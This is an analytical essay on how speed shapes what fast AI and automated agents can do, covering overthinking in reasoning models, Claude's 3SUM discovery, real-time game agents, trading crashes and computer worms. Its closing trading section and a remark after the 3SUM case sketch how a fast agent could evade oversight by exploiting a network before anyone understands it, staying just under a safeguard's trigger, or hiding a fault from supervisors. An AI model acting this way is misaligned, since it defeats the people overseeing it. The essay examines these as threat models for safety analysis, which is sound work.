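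Thinking longer can also change whether a model answers at all. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a factual question that OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b declined to answer at low effort, after considering a few possibilities. When it reasoned for longer, it gradually became confident and gave a wrong answer. It had gained no information, so someone who considered only what it could learn in the extra time would have predicted no change.

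*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that shorter answers are more accurate on average than longer ones. Hard problems take longer and also produce more errors, so this alone doesn't show that extra thinking does harm. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, also found that faster moves were better in more than 80,000 moves by professional chess players. The players took longer when the position was complex or the best move was unclear. Among moves that took equally long, those made with more time left on the clock were better. Isolating the effect of speed requires keeping the problem the same and changing only the time, as the chess experiments and the tracking of flip events do.

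Several of these results come from fairly small models. Leading models benefit more from extra time. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scores higher at higher effort settings. Overthinking may therefore be a weakness that better training reduces. For now, it makes models harder to predict without making them more capable.

### The 3SUM and shortest-paths result

The questions in these tests already have known answers. A result from October 2026 is a better example of long thinking that led to something new. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and in decades of work researchers had improved on it only by small factors. The textbook method for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network takes about *n*³ steps. Many researchers assumed that nobody could reduce these exponents,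 and argued from this that many other problems were hard too.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. This refuted both assumptions, but the saving has no practical use, since *n*^0.0008 is about 1.01 for a million numbers and the method has enormous overheads. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research version of the company's model Claude to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found the algorithm, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input.

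That is about 12 million words, which would take a person 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, to read. Claude Fable 5.1, at 69 tokens a second, can generate that much in a single stream in under three days, so nobody could have followed the session by reading along.

Both problems reduce to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only a small share of the entries in the product is needed. You can compute the needed entries one by one, or compute the whole product with a fast method and throw most of it away. Claude's algorithm starts on the fast method, which breaks the work into a tree of smaller multiplications, and skips every branch that no needed entry depends on. This doesn't work well with most fast methods, but it does with one that Coppersmith published in 1982, which relies on an identity Schönhage published the year before.

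Researchers had foreseen the right kind of plan, but not the particular one that worked. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Since 2019 Vassilevska Williams had been convinced that a related set of conjectures was false, and she had told students how one might refute them. One of those students, Shyan Akmal, tried a few more identities and wrote up the attempts by March 2023. The employee who started the session had less information than they did, and would have had little reason to expect even this kind of result.

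Understanding the algorithm afterwards was far easier than finding it. Anthropic showed it to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026. Within weeks they had simplified and strengthened it, and they wrote their main section for non-experts. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 14 October 2026) gives a simpler proof with weaker exponents. It computes each entry of a small product from six multiplications in a shared pool, minus one private multiplication. Both pairs had help from AI models, so the timing doesn't show how fast unaided people would have been. Still, the algorithm isn't an example of Arbital's strong form of uncontainability, in which people wouldn't recognise a solution even when they saw it.

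Some people can also foresee an outcome without knowing how anyone will get there. Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved another long-standing assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. It holds that for some problems computers can do little better than try nearly every possible answer. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, says he felt vindicated. Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed it with Russell Impagliazzo, was surprised. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer, who could have explained the thinking behind the result.

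#### Speed or quality?

A capable person could have found the 3SUM algorithm given enough time. Its ingredients were more than 40 years old, and two experts had been working on almost the same idea. Vassilevska Williams believes that two prompts to a publicly available model, with Akmal's notes and Coppersmith's paper attached, would have been enough to find it. This supports the argument from equal quality, at least in this case.

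Even if people could have found the result, speed may not be why a machine found it first. Researchers had spent decades on 3SUM and shortest paths, far more than 20 weeks of thought, so they should easily have found it first if thinking time were all that mattered. Claude may have been better at choosing which identity to try, or it may have benefited from knowing both the old papers on matrix multiplication and the newer ones on hardness. It may also have been lucky, since we can't tell from a published success how many other sessions failed.

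The comparison somewhat understates the effect of speed, though, because most of that human effort went into other approaches. People don't spend years on a problem they think is hopeless, but a system that needs only hours or days can try it anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI had one internal model work on about 4,000 mathematical problems, mostly with a single prompt that told it to solve them even if they were open. The model used an average of three hours of computing for each solution it found, and OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. For an earlier batch, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to solve ten open problems at roughly $2,000.

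Speed can lead to new plans even if a person could have taken each step, because a fast mind can try ideas that will probably fail without losing much time. Forecasters who consider only the options that would be worth a human's time will miss these plans. They could instead list the options people have dismissed because they would take too long, which is easier than finding the solutions.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams could take several weeks to understand the algorithm because nothing depended on it in the meantime. An agent that found a new way into a computer network and used it immediately would have had those weeks to act before anyone understood its method.

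## What happens in real-time games when only speed differs?

A chess position stays the same while a player thinks, but a real-time game continues, so a slow player's good decision may no longer fit the situation by the time the player acts. Real-time games are a good way to study the reaction effect because researchers can delay a player's actions without changing its skill and see how much worse it does.

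### Slowing down a language model

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players mine minerals, construct buildings, train soldiers and try to destroy the opponent's base, all at the same time. In late 2024, Lester Leong used a text version of the game to test how delay affects a language model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo received summaries of the game and replied with a list of orders, which the software carried out in sequence. The model took an average of 6.15 seconds to respond.

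The original 2023 experiments with the text version paused the game during each response, and the model won 11 of 20 games against a fairly hard built-in opponent. When Leong let the game keep running, the model lost every game at that level. Leong therefore switched to the easiest built-in opponent, a simple program that follows fixed rules, and added more and more delay.

| Added delay | Average response time | Wins in 10 games |
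|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 seconds | 10 |
| 100% | 12.3 seconds | 10 |
| 200% | 18.5 seconds | 9 |
| 300% | 24.6 seconds | 7 |
| 400% | 30.8 seconds | 2 |
| 500% | 36.9 seconds | 0 |

Ten games per row is a small sample. A player that wins 70% of its games in the long run will win at least nine out of ten about 15% of the time, so the difference between nine wins and seven could easily be luck. But chance can't plausibly explain the fall from ten wins to none.

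The slowed model could still assess the game accurately. In one game that it lost, it correctly named the enemy's units, described an early attack by a strong ground army, and recommended more buildings for training soldiers. But it couldn't give orders fast enough to follow that recommendation, so it had only one such building and 12,120 unspent minerals, enough for about 80 more.

Leong's view that the model made the right decision at every step seems too generous. Almost 14 minutes into that game, the model still treated it as being in the early stages, and four of its next ten orders were for more workers. But without the delay, the same model beat this opponent in all ten games despite these weaknesses.

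The writer Gwern Branwen objected that the model had never trained at these speeds, so it played worse than a slow player could. A player that expects to be slow would concentrate on its economy and long-term strategy and build defences that fire without orders, while a fast player would rely on close control of its soldiers in battle. Anyone who used Leong's results to judge the safety of a slowed-down AI would therefore underestimate what the AI can do. Branwen suggested training agents from scratch at many different speed ratios, in a game as simple as Pong. Leong replied that a better reasoning model might notice that it was too slow and change its strategy without any training.

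The same objection applies if the slowed model stands in for people facing a fast AI. People who know they will be slow can prepare for it, so the test is a better guide to what happens when a fast opponent catches them unprepared.

### When a better player is too slow

Researchers have since built more careful tests of the same problem. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) describes the general case, in which an agent chooses an action based on what it has seen, but the situation changes before the action takes effect. The result depends on both the quality and the speed of the decision. The paper tests language models on this in simulated trading and in the fighting game Street Fighter.

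*The World Won't Wait* (2026) compares two models, GPT-6.1-sol and Jev, in games with and without time pressure. GPT-6.1-sol takes about 19 seconds per response, and Jev is much faster. When the games pause for each response, GPT-6.1-sol does better in five of the six game types. When the games keep running, it scores 1.51 on average and Jev scores 13.51. The models differ in more than speed, but pausing the games removes most of Jev's advantage, so its lead in the running games must come mainly from responding sooner.

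In *ROAR* (2026), models that can process images play a multiplayer shooting game. Every model had a lower average score in real time than in paused games, and the biggest drop was in the level where agents had to cooperate. A late decision does extra damage there because teammates depend on it. Delay also changed the models' relative performance, so a ranking from paused games may not predict which model will win in real time.

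A slow model can sometimes do its hard thinking before the game, which is close to what Branwen thought a slow player should do. *Program Distillation* (2026) turns a model's skill into small programs that run without the model, and reports better decisions with less delay.

### AlphaStar and the dispute over clicking

The best-known dispute about speed in a game concerns AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program from Google's DeepMind. In December 2018, it beat two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. When DeepMind announced the results in January 2019, it said AlphaStar had played at about human speed. Many players disagreed and thought it had won by clicking faster than any person could.

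Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, checked this against recordings of the games. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute and MaNa 270. In their fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached a rate of 495 a minute and MaNa 615. MaNa's peak overstates his useful speed, because it came early in the game and consisted mostly of switching back and forth between workers and a building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar's peak came in battle, when its actions had to be precise and well timed.

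Korzekwa also looked at 15 games between human professionals and found no player who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 useful actions a minute in combat. One professional won with a combat peak of only 215. AlphaStar's peak was nearly 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that this was harder to establish than many critics thought.

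Besides speed, AlphaStar had another advantage in those ten games: it could see everything within range of all its units and buildings at once, while a person sees one screenful at a time. MaNa won a later game against a version that had to move its view as a human player does. But that version had also had only half as much training, and MaNa found a tactic it handled badly, so the result doesn't show how much the wider view had helped.

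There is also good evidence that speed alone wasn't enough. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier programs could take tens of thousands of actions a minute and still hadn't beaten even strong amateurs. AlphaStar must have been better than those programs at deciding what to do.

DeepMind then consulted professional players and limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. AlphaStar had to use a camera view like a person's, with a delay of about 110 milliseconds between observing and acting. It also had to choose in advance when to observe again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to unexpected events.

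Under these limits, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's European server in 2019. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with each of the game's three races, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. Its best rating was 6,275, slightly below TLO's 6,334. So AlphaStar could beat nearly everyone without superhuman clicking, but it no longer looked clearly better than TLO, a professional it had earlier beaten 5–0. That comparison is rough, because TLO had played those five games with an unfamiliar race.

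#### Too much speed can make a player worse

DeepMind also trained versions of AlphaStar with different action limits and rated them against the same set of opponents. On this rating scale, the game's easiest built-in opponent scores 418 and its "elite" opponent scores 603.

| Maximum actions in five seconds | Rating |
|---|---|
| About 2 | 1,145 |
| 5 or 6 | 1,419 |
| 11 | 1,536 |
| 22 (AlphaStar's normal limit) | 1,540 |
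| 44 | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the normal limit made almost no difference, while removing it lowered the rating by 148 points. Vinyals and colleagues hadn't expected this. They suggest that the faster versions may have spent their training perfecting unit control in battle and so learned fewer strategies.

If that is right, speed can make an agent's plans easier to foresee, because an agent that wins fights through quick reactions has less need for an original plan. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, sees a similar tendency across game-playing programs, which often end up with a weaker strategy if it is easier to discover. The effect might disappear with more training. The training runs were short and used a single map, and an agent with no speed limit can in principle do everything a limited one can.

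### Players that learned to cope with delay

Testing Branwen's objection requires a slowed player that has trained with the delay. Sony AI's GT Sophy, built for the racing game Gran Turismo Sport, has been tested this way. It normally reacts in 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with a commonly quoted 200 to 250 for professional athletes. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions retrained with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds all still achieved superhuman lap times.

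Training probably only partly explains why GT Sophy coped so much better than Leong's model. GT Sophy's longest added delay was a quarter of a second, while the language model's was half a minute. GT Sophy was also driving alone on a single track. The road ahead doesn't change, and GT Sophy receives a map of roughly the next six seconds, so it can allow for a short delay by steering for where the car is about to be. An opponent who can suddenly do something else is much harder to allow for. A delay therefore does the most harm when the player can't predict what will happen during it.

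Wurman and colleagues also found no substantial gain from letting GT Sophy act more than 10 times a second, though they tried rates from 5 to 60. In July 2021, a team of four GT Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best players, 86 points to 70. Sony AI then improved GT Sophy's training and gave it a larger neural network, neither of which was meant to make it react faster, and it won the October rematch 104 to 52.

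Even so, GT Sophy showed the drivers something new. Igor Fraga, one of the champions who raced against its lap times, said it took some corners in a way that drivers had never realised was possible. Another, Tomoaki Yamanaka, thought its unusual moves made sense once you saw them. Valerio Gallo's best time on one track was 114.466 seconds, against GT Sophy's 114.249. After seeing how GT Sophy drove it, he got down to 114.181. If the delayed versions took similar lines, this novelty came from practice rather than fast reactions, and people could learn from it by watching.

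OpenAI Five also had a reaction time close to a person's. OpenAI built it to play Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes fight over a map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives its average reaction time as 217 milliseconds and a typical person's as about 250. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. The games allowed only 17 of the usual 117 heroes, and the wins against the public include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned.

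A lead of 33 milliseconds is unlikely to explain results like these, but that figure also understates how much faster OpenAI Five was. A program with human reflexes can still respond much sooner than a person if it notices and decides faster. OpenAI Five received all the available information at every step, while a person has to click around the map to find it. Human teammates also have to agree on what to do, whereas near-identical copies of one network controlled all five heroes. According to Scharre, OpenAI Five countered attacks faster than people could, even with a delay meant to match human reactions.

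OpenAI Five's plans were mostly familiar. Berner and colleagues describe its style as broadly similar to human play, although it moved heroes around the map more, used up resources sooner and took more carefully judged risks with injured heroes. In four days of public games, 29 teams beat it a total of 42 times.

### A known plan that people couldn't use

In the examples so far, speed mostly helped players carry out ordinary plans. It can also let them use plans that people have thought of but can't carry out well enough. This seems to have happened in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air combat contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that on 20 August 2020 a program from the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", by five fights to none.

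Heron's program flew straight at its opponent, fired its gun and turned away at the last moment, sometimes less than 100 feet from a collision. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations*, pilots in training are normally not allowed to face each other head-on or come within 500 feet. A pilot who destroys an enemy at such short range may also fly into the wreckage.

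People had clearly imagined this kind of attack, since the training rules forbid it, although the article describes the program's approach as unimaginable for human pilots. They had ruled it out because it was too dangerous to practise and very hard to do well. Scharre quotes a fighter pilot who considered such split-second shots almost impossible for a person.

Suppose two aircraft attack each other head-on, each flying at 200 metres a second. Their closing speed is 400 metres a second, so the distance between them shrinks from 500 feet to 100 feet in about 0.3 seconds. A person who takes a quarter of a second to react has almost no time left to correct their aim or turn away. For a program that reacts in a few hundredths of a second, the same attack may be reasonable.

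Speed can therefore give an agent more usable plans without giving it any new ideas. This makes the novelty and reaction effects harder to separate, because a forecaster who lists only what a sensible pilot would do will miss the attack, even though it is familiar. Forecasters might find such plans in safety rules, which record what people thought of and decided not to do.

It is harder to say how much of the win was due to speed. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, credit the program's very accurate shooting, and note that the programs had perfect information about the state of the fight, which they consider unrealistic. Heron also beat the runner-up, a Lockheed Martin program, by 16 kills to 4. Human reflexes can't explain that result, so Heron's training must have mattered a great deal. The ban probably helped too, because it had kept human pilots from practising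 against head-on attacks. The simulated fights also carried no risk of death, which might have made a person more willing to try a head-on attack.

Banger had watched Heron's earlier fights and knew what attack to expect, but that wasn't enough to stop it in these five fights. The Center for Public Integrity reports that the pilot tried to evade the attack but lost every fight without firing a shot. After four defeats, the pilot said that the standard things fighter pilots do weren't working, according to Verdict. In the fifth fight Banger manoeuvred more aggressively and survived the first few passes before losing. With more attempts, the pilot might have found a proper defence.

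## What does high-frequency trading show about fast agents with simple strategies?

Traders in financial markets are in Banger's position every day. They know roughly what the fastest programs are about to do, but they can't act in time and lose money as a result.

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Much of their business is market making, which means offering to buy a share at one price and to sell it at a slightly higher one. A market maker who buys at £9.99 and sells at £10.01 earns two pence whenever a buyer and a seller both turn up. But the market maker can lose money if the share's value changes before it updates its offers. If news makes the share worth £10.05, anyone who buys at £10.01 before the market maker cancels the offer gains four pence at the market maker's expense. Traders call this sniping, or latency arbitrage.

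*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes latency arbitrage as an opportunity so mechanical and obvious that taking it is mainly a contest of speed. When the price of a contract tied to the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago, for example, the prices of funds that track the index should jump too, and programs race to buy the funds at the old price. A US share trades on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a price change on one starts a race on the rest. Economists have published models of these strategies, and anyone who saw the two prices side by side would know which trade to make.

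### A race to make an obvious trade

Traders normally profit from knowing something that others don't, but a 2015 model by Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim explains why fast traders profit from news that everyone can see. Exchanges process requests one at a time, in order of arrival, so even if a hundred firms with identical machines see the news at the same instant, one request comes first and gets the trade. The three economists estimated that racing to exploit price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a single fund that tracks the index was worth about $75 million a year.

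Trading races were difficult to measure in full because ordinary exchange data leave out failed orders, and therefore the traders who lost. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for 43 trading days in 2015. The records contained 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's summary of the study, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

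An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person's reaction time of a quarter of a second is at least 25,000 times as long. Light travels only 1.5 to 3 kilometres in 5 to 10 millionths of a second, which is why firms pay for space next to exchanges and on their roofs. The average race was worth about £2, but races made up about a fifth of all trading, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate the stakes at around $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

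A person could forecast almost everything about one of these races. It will follow a jump in a related price, everyone will attempt the same trade, and one of six firms will probably win, since the top six win 82% of races. The exact winner is harder to forecast. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't let a person win, so the firms' advantage comes almost entirely from faster reactions.

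Slow traders can still use the forecast to set their prices. In one version of the model, a slow firm loses every race over its own offers but breaks even because the gap between its buying and selling prices covers the losses. Real traders seem to do something similar, since firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the offers that racers took. Firms can set prices this way because the losses are small and happen at a fairly steady rate. Other investors pay for these losses through the wider gap, and Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper.

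### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and for shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that account's description of the main events and adds an analysis of who was trading.

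Traders were already nervous. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, mentions bad economic news from Europe and a growing shortage of buyers. The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:32–2:45 | The program sold about 35,000 of them. High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. Other traders bought E-minis and sold shares, which spread the pressure to the stock market. |
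| 2:45:28 | Standing orders to buy had shrunk to under 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and E-mini prices steadied and began to rise. |
| 2:40–3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini was back near its level before the drop. |

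Preliminary slides by the SEC and CFTC (2010) show the S&P 500 down 1.8% on the day at 2:00, 4.4% at 2:40 and 8.6% at its low a few minutes later.

The fund's program followed a simple rule. Each minute it tried to sell 9% of the volume that had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next, so it tried to sell more when volume rose. High volume usually means plenty of buyers. But volume can also rise because worried traders are getting rid of contracts they have just bought, and the program then sells faster even though few traders want to buy.

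The fast programs didn't do anything new either. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, including which account made each trade. The accounts they classified as high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as they had earlier in the week, but the slower market makers changed their pattern. Someone who had studied the fast programs on Monday could have correctly described how they would behave on Thursday without foreseeing the crash.

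All the intermediaries combined never held a net total of more than 6,000 contracts over those four days, and the fund wanted to sell 75,000. Anyone who knew both figures would have had a good warning, but E-mini traders can't see who is behind each order or how much more that trader intends to sell.

During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then restarted with an auction. Five seconds was ample time for programs to place new buy orders, though far too short for people to meet and decide what to do. Prices began to recover while the fund still had more than half of its contracts left to sell. This is good evidence that the pause helped, but it comes from a single crash, and prices may have been close to recovering anyway. The pause also covered only the E-mini, and some shares and funds kept falling after it ended.

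### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its software cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the events in detail. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, which carried out a customer's order by sending many smaller ones to the market, but left the code on its servers. The function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The new software reused the signal that had once switched on Power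 Peg. When trading began on 1 August, orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server and started the old function, which kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders were complete.

Over the next 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. A person making the same mistake by hand, at one order every ten seconds, would have placed 270 orders in that time.

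Knight's staff had an early warning. From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But exceeding the limit didn't stop the orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display limits or keep up with the volume.

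Technicians then looked for the fault while the system went on trading. At one point they tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly. Those servers still had the old code, so they also started running Power Peg, and the losses grew faster.

The system kept repeating the same mistake, so people didn't need to predict anything clever. Knight could have stopped it without understanding the fault by disconnecting the system from the market. But that would have interrupted legitimate business, so somebody had to decide that the problem was serious enough, and Knight had no procedure for making that decision. Human reflexes accounted for almost none of the delay. The software's speed mattered because it determined how much damage each minute of hesitation caused.

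### Price moves that last less than a second

Some sudden price moves end before a person could react. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, with at least ten price changes in a row in the same direction. They found 18,520, or a dozen or so per trading day across the market. One of the crashes they illustrate lasted 25 milliseconds.

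The sizes of the moves that took longer than a second followed a power law, in which doubling the size of a move makes it rarer by a fixed factor. Price changes over hours and days often follow this pattern too. The pattern broke down for faster moves, below about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes. Johnson and colleagues point out that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. They conclude that people stop taking part at these speeds and the market enters an "all-machine phase". In the published version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), they argue that greater speed can produce a new kind of behaviour as well as faster versions of the old.

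Their explanation is crowding. In their model, *N* traders react to the last *m* price movements, and there are 2^(*m*+1) different strategies. A program that has to act within milliseconds must be simple, so it uses little of the price history and *m* is small. Many programs then share a few strategies and trade in the same direction at once. With 1,000 traders and *m* = 10, there are 2,048 strategies, and the model's formula gives a typical price fluctuation of about 23 units. With *m* = 3, there are only 16 strategies, and the fluctuation is between 144 and 204 units. *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013) quotes Johnson calling such a group a "cyber mob".

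These data show prices but not who was trading. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between explanations may require knowing who the traders were.

One alternative explanation is that few orders were waiting to be filled. A buyer who wants shares immediately takes the cheapest offers first, then more expensive ones. If 10,000 shares are on offer at $50, an order for 300 leaves the price where it was. If there are only 100 at $50, 100 at $50.20 and 100 at $50.45, the same order pushes the price up by 0.9%, whether a person or a program sent it. That is enough to count as an extreme event if the rise happens in ten or more steps.

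Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, found that at least 60% of the events they studied in 2007 and 2008 mainly resulted from large orders to trade immediately. They judged an order's size by its effect on the price, so a modest order could count as large in a thin market. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared those results with new data on 100 heavily traded shares in each of 2014 and 2021. They counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, about a third of the latter on a single day during a rush to buy certain shares. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, and the biggest jumps tended to follow only a small volume of trades. Most events occurred soon after the main trading session opened or after it closed. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that brief shortages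 of orders are the main cause, regardless of who is trading.

This fits the timing and the volumes better than a crowd of programs all buying at once. But Henrichs and colleagues couldn't see who was trading either. They infer that who was trading doesn't matter, since the events looked similar in 2007–2008, when people still did much of the trading, and in 2021, when people did very little. They don't rule out other causes.

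Studies that distinguish between types of trader give fast programs a smaller but real part in sudden price shocks. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean, in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found no evidence that high-frequency traders trigger extreme price shocks, but found that they make the shocks worse by adding to the imbalance between buyers and sellers. *How do participants behave during flash events?* (2018), a study by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, found that the firms driving the price were on average those that mainly trade for clients, and that some of these firms had technology similar to that of high-frequency traders.

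Fast programs can also cause the shortage of orders, because a market maker that reacts in microseconds can withdraw its offers just as quickly. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) links such "fleeting liquidity" to very fast crashes with few trades. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) cites an estimate that fleeting liquidity may have contributed to 38% of mini flash crashes from 2006 to 2011. It also reports the SEC's view that most mini flash crashes begin with human error.

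No person could have reacted to a crash that lasted 25 milliseconds before it ended, so Johnson and colleagues are right that only machines can act on this timescale. Their claim that speed created a new kind of behaviour is much less certain, because ordinary orders in a thin market can explain many of these events.

### When each program is predictable and the market isn't

The outcome of the 2010 crash was harder to predict than the behaviour of the individual programs involved, whereas Deep Blue's programmers were fairly sure how a game would end but unsure of the moves. The fund's program followed a one-line rule and the fast traders behaved as usual, but hardly anyone could have predicted that the market would fall and recover within 40 minutes. That would have required knowing which programs were running, what each already held, how many orders were waiting, and in what sequence new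 ones would arrive. *A new sociology of humans and machines* makes the general point that people can't deduce the collective outcome from the behaviour of the humans or the machines alone.

Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow*, gives an example from half a second of trading in shares of the energy company Suncor. Reports of earlier trades arrived late and in bunches. Johnson suggests that programs relying on these reports treated each bunch as a sudden burst of activity and placed orders in response, and the price moved abruptly a few milliseconds later. If so, each program worked as designed, and their combined behavior caused the disturbance.

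Sometimes the cause of a market event is unclear even in hindsight. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* describes official reports on the 2010 crash and on a similar event in US government bonds on 15 October 2014. Investigators of the 2014 event had data on individual participants and still found no clear, single cause. The 3SUM algorithm, by contrast, was hard to find but fairly easy to understand afterwards.

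Johnson and colleagues' model implies that even in a fast market, the next price move is almost certain just before a crash, because so many programs are set to trade in the same direction. Somebody who knew the programs' strategies could predict the crash and perhaps prevent it by adding a few traders who did the opposite. But nobody has a full list of the strategies in use, and a forecaster who did would have only milliseconds to use it.

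Speed isn't necessary for this kind of surprise either. In a bank run, each depositor does something easy to understand, and the bank can still fail without warning. Speed mainly leaves people less time to notice what is happening and interrupt it. If crowding works as Johnson and colleagues think, speed also makes the surprises larger by forcing programs to be simple and therefore alike. Thousands of copies of one AI model could be alike because they are copies, even if each had plenty of time to think.

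### How far trading programs resemble a fast mind

A sniping program reacts thousands of times faster than a person but does very little thinking in that time. A system at *k* = 1,000, by contrast, could use its extra time to look for a better plan. Markets are therefore good evidence about the reaction effect but poor evidence about whether a fast thinker's plans would be new to people.

Errors in financial markets are also unusually easy to undo. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled many of the trades made at absurd prices, and the E-mini had recovered by 3:08. Knight's loss was permanent, but it was a loss of money, and much of that money went to the other side of the trades. People can't reverse the theft of a secret or the destruction of a machine in the same way.

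Stopping the E-mini was easy because all trading in it passes through one company's platform. Shares trade in dozens of places, so a complete halt is harder to arrange. An agent acting across the open internet might not depend on any one operator.

Most importantly, the programs weren't trying to defeat the people supervising them. The E-mini's safeguard was set to act when a chain of automatic orders threatened to move the price by more than six index points. An agent that knew about this limit and aimed to keep prices falling could have tried to stay just inside it. Knight's software didn't hide what it was doing, yet the company's staff still made matters worse by removing the wrong code. An agent at *k* = 1,000 would have had a month of thinking time in the 45 minutes they took, and could have used some of it to make the fault harder to find.

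## Why did a computer worm predicted in public still outrun its defenders?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine through a security flaw, without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Unlike Knight's software, it spreads against the wishes of the machines' operators. In August 2002, three researchers warned in print that worms could spread too fast for any human response. In January 2003, such a worm, Slammer, infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Six months earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that Slammer used.

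### Code Red

The forecast grew out of an earlier and much slower worm, Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web server software. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, traces the outbreak. The security company eEye published the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version appeared on 12 July but spread slowly because of a programming error. A corrected version started at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. It infected almost 360,000 machines in under 14 hours, at a peak rate of more than 2,000 a minute, and stopped at midnight only because its author had programmed it to.

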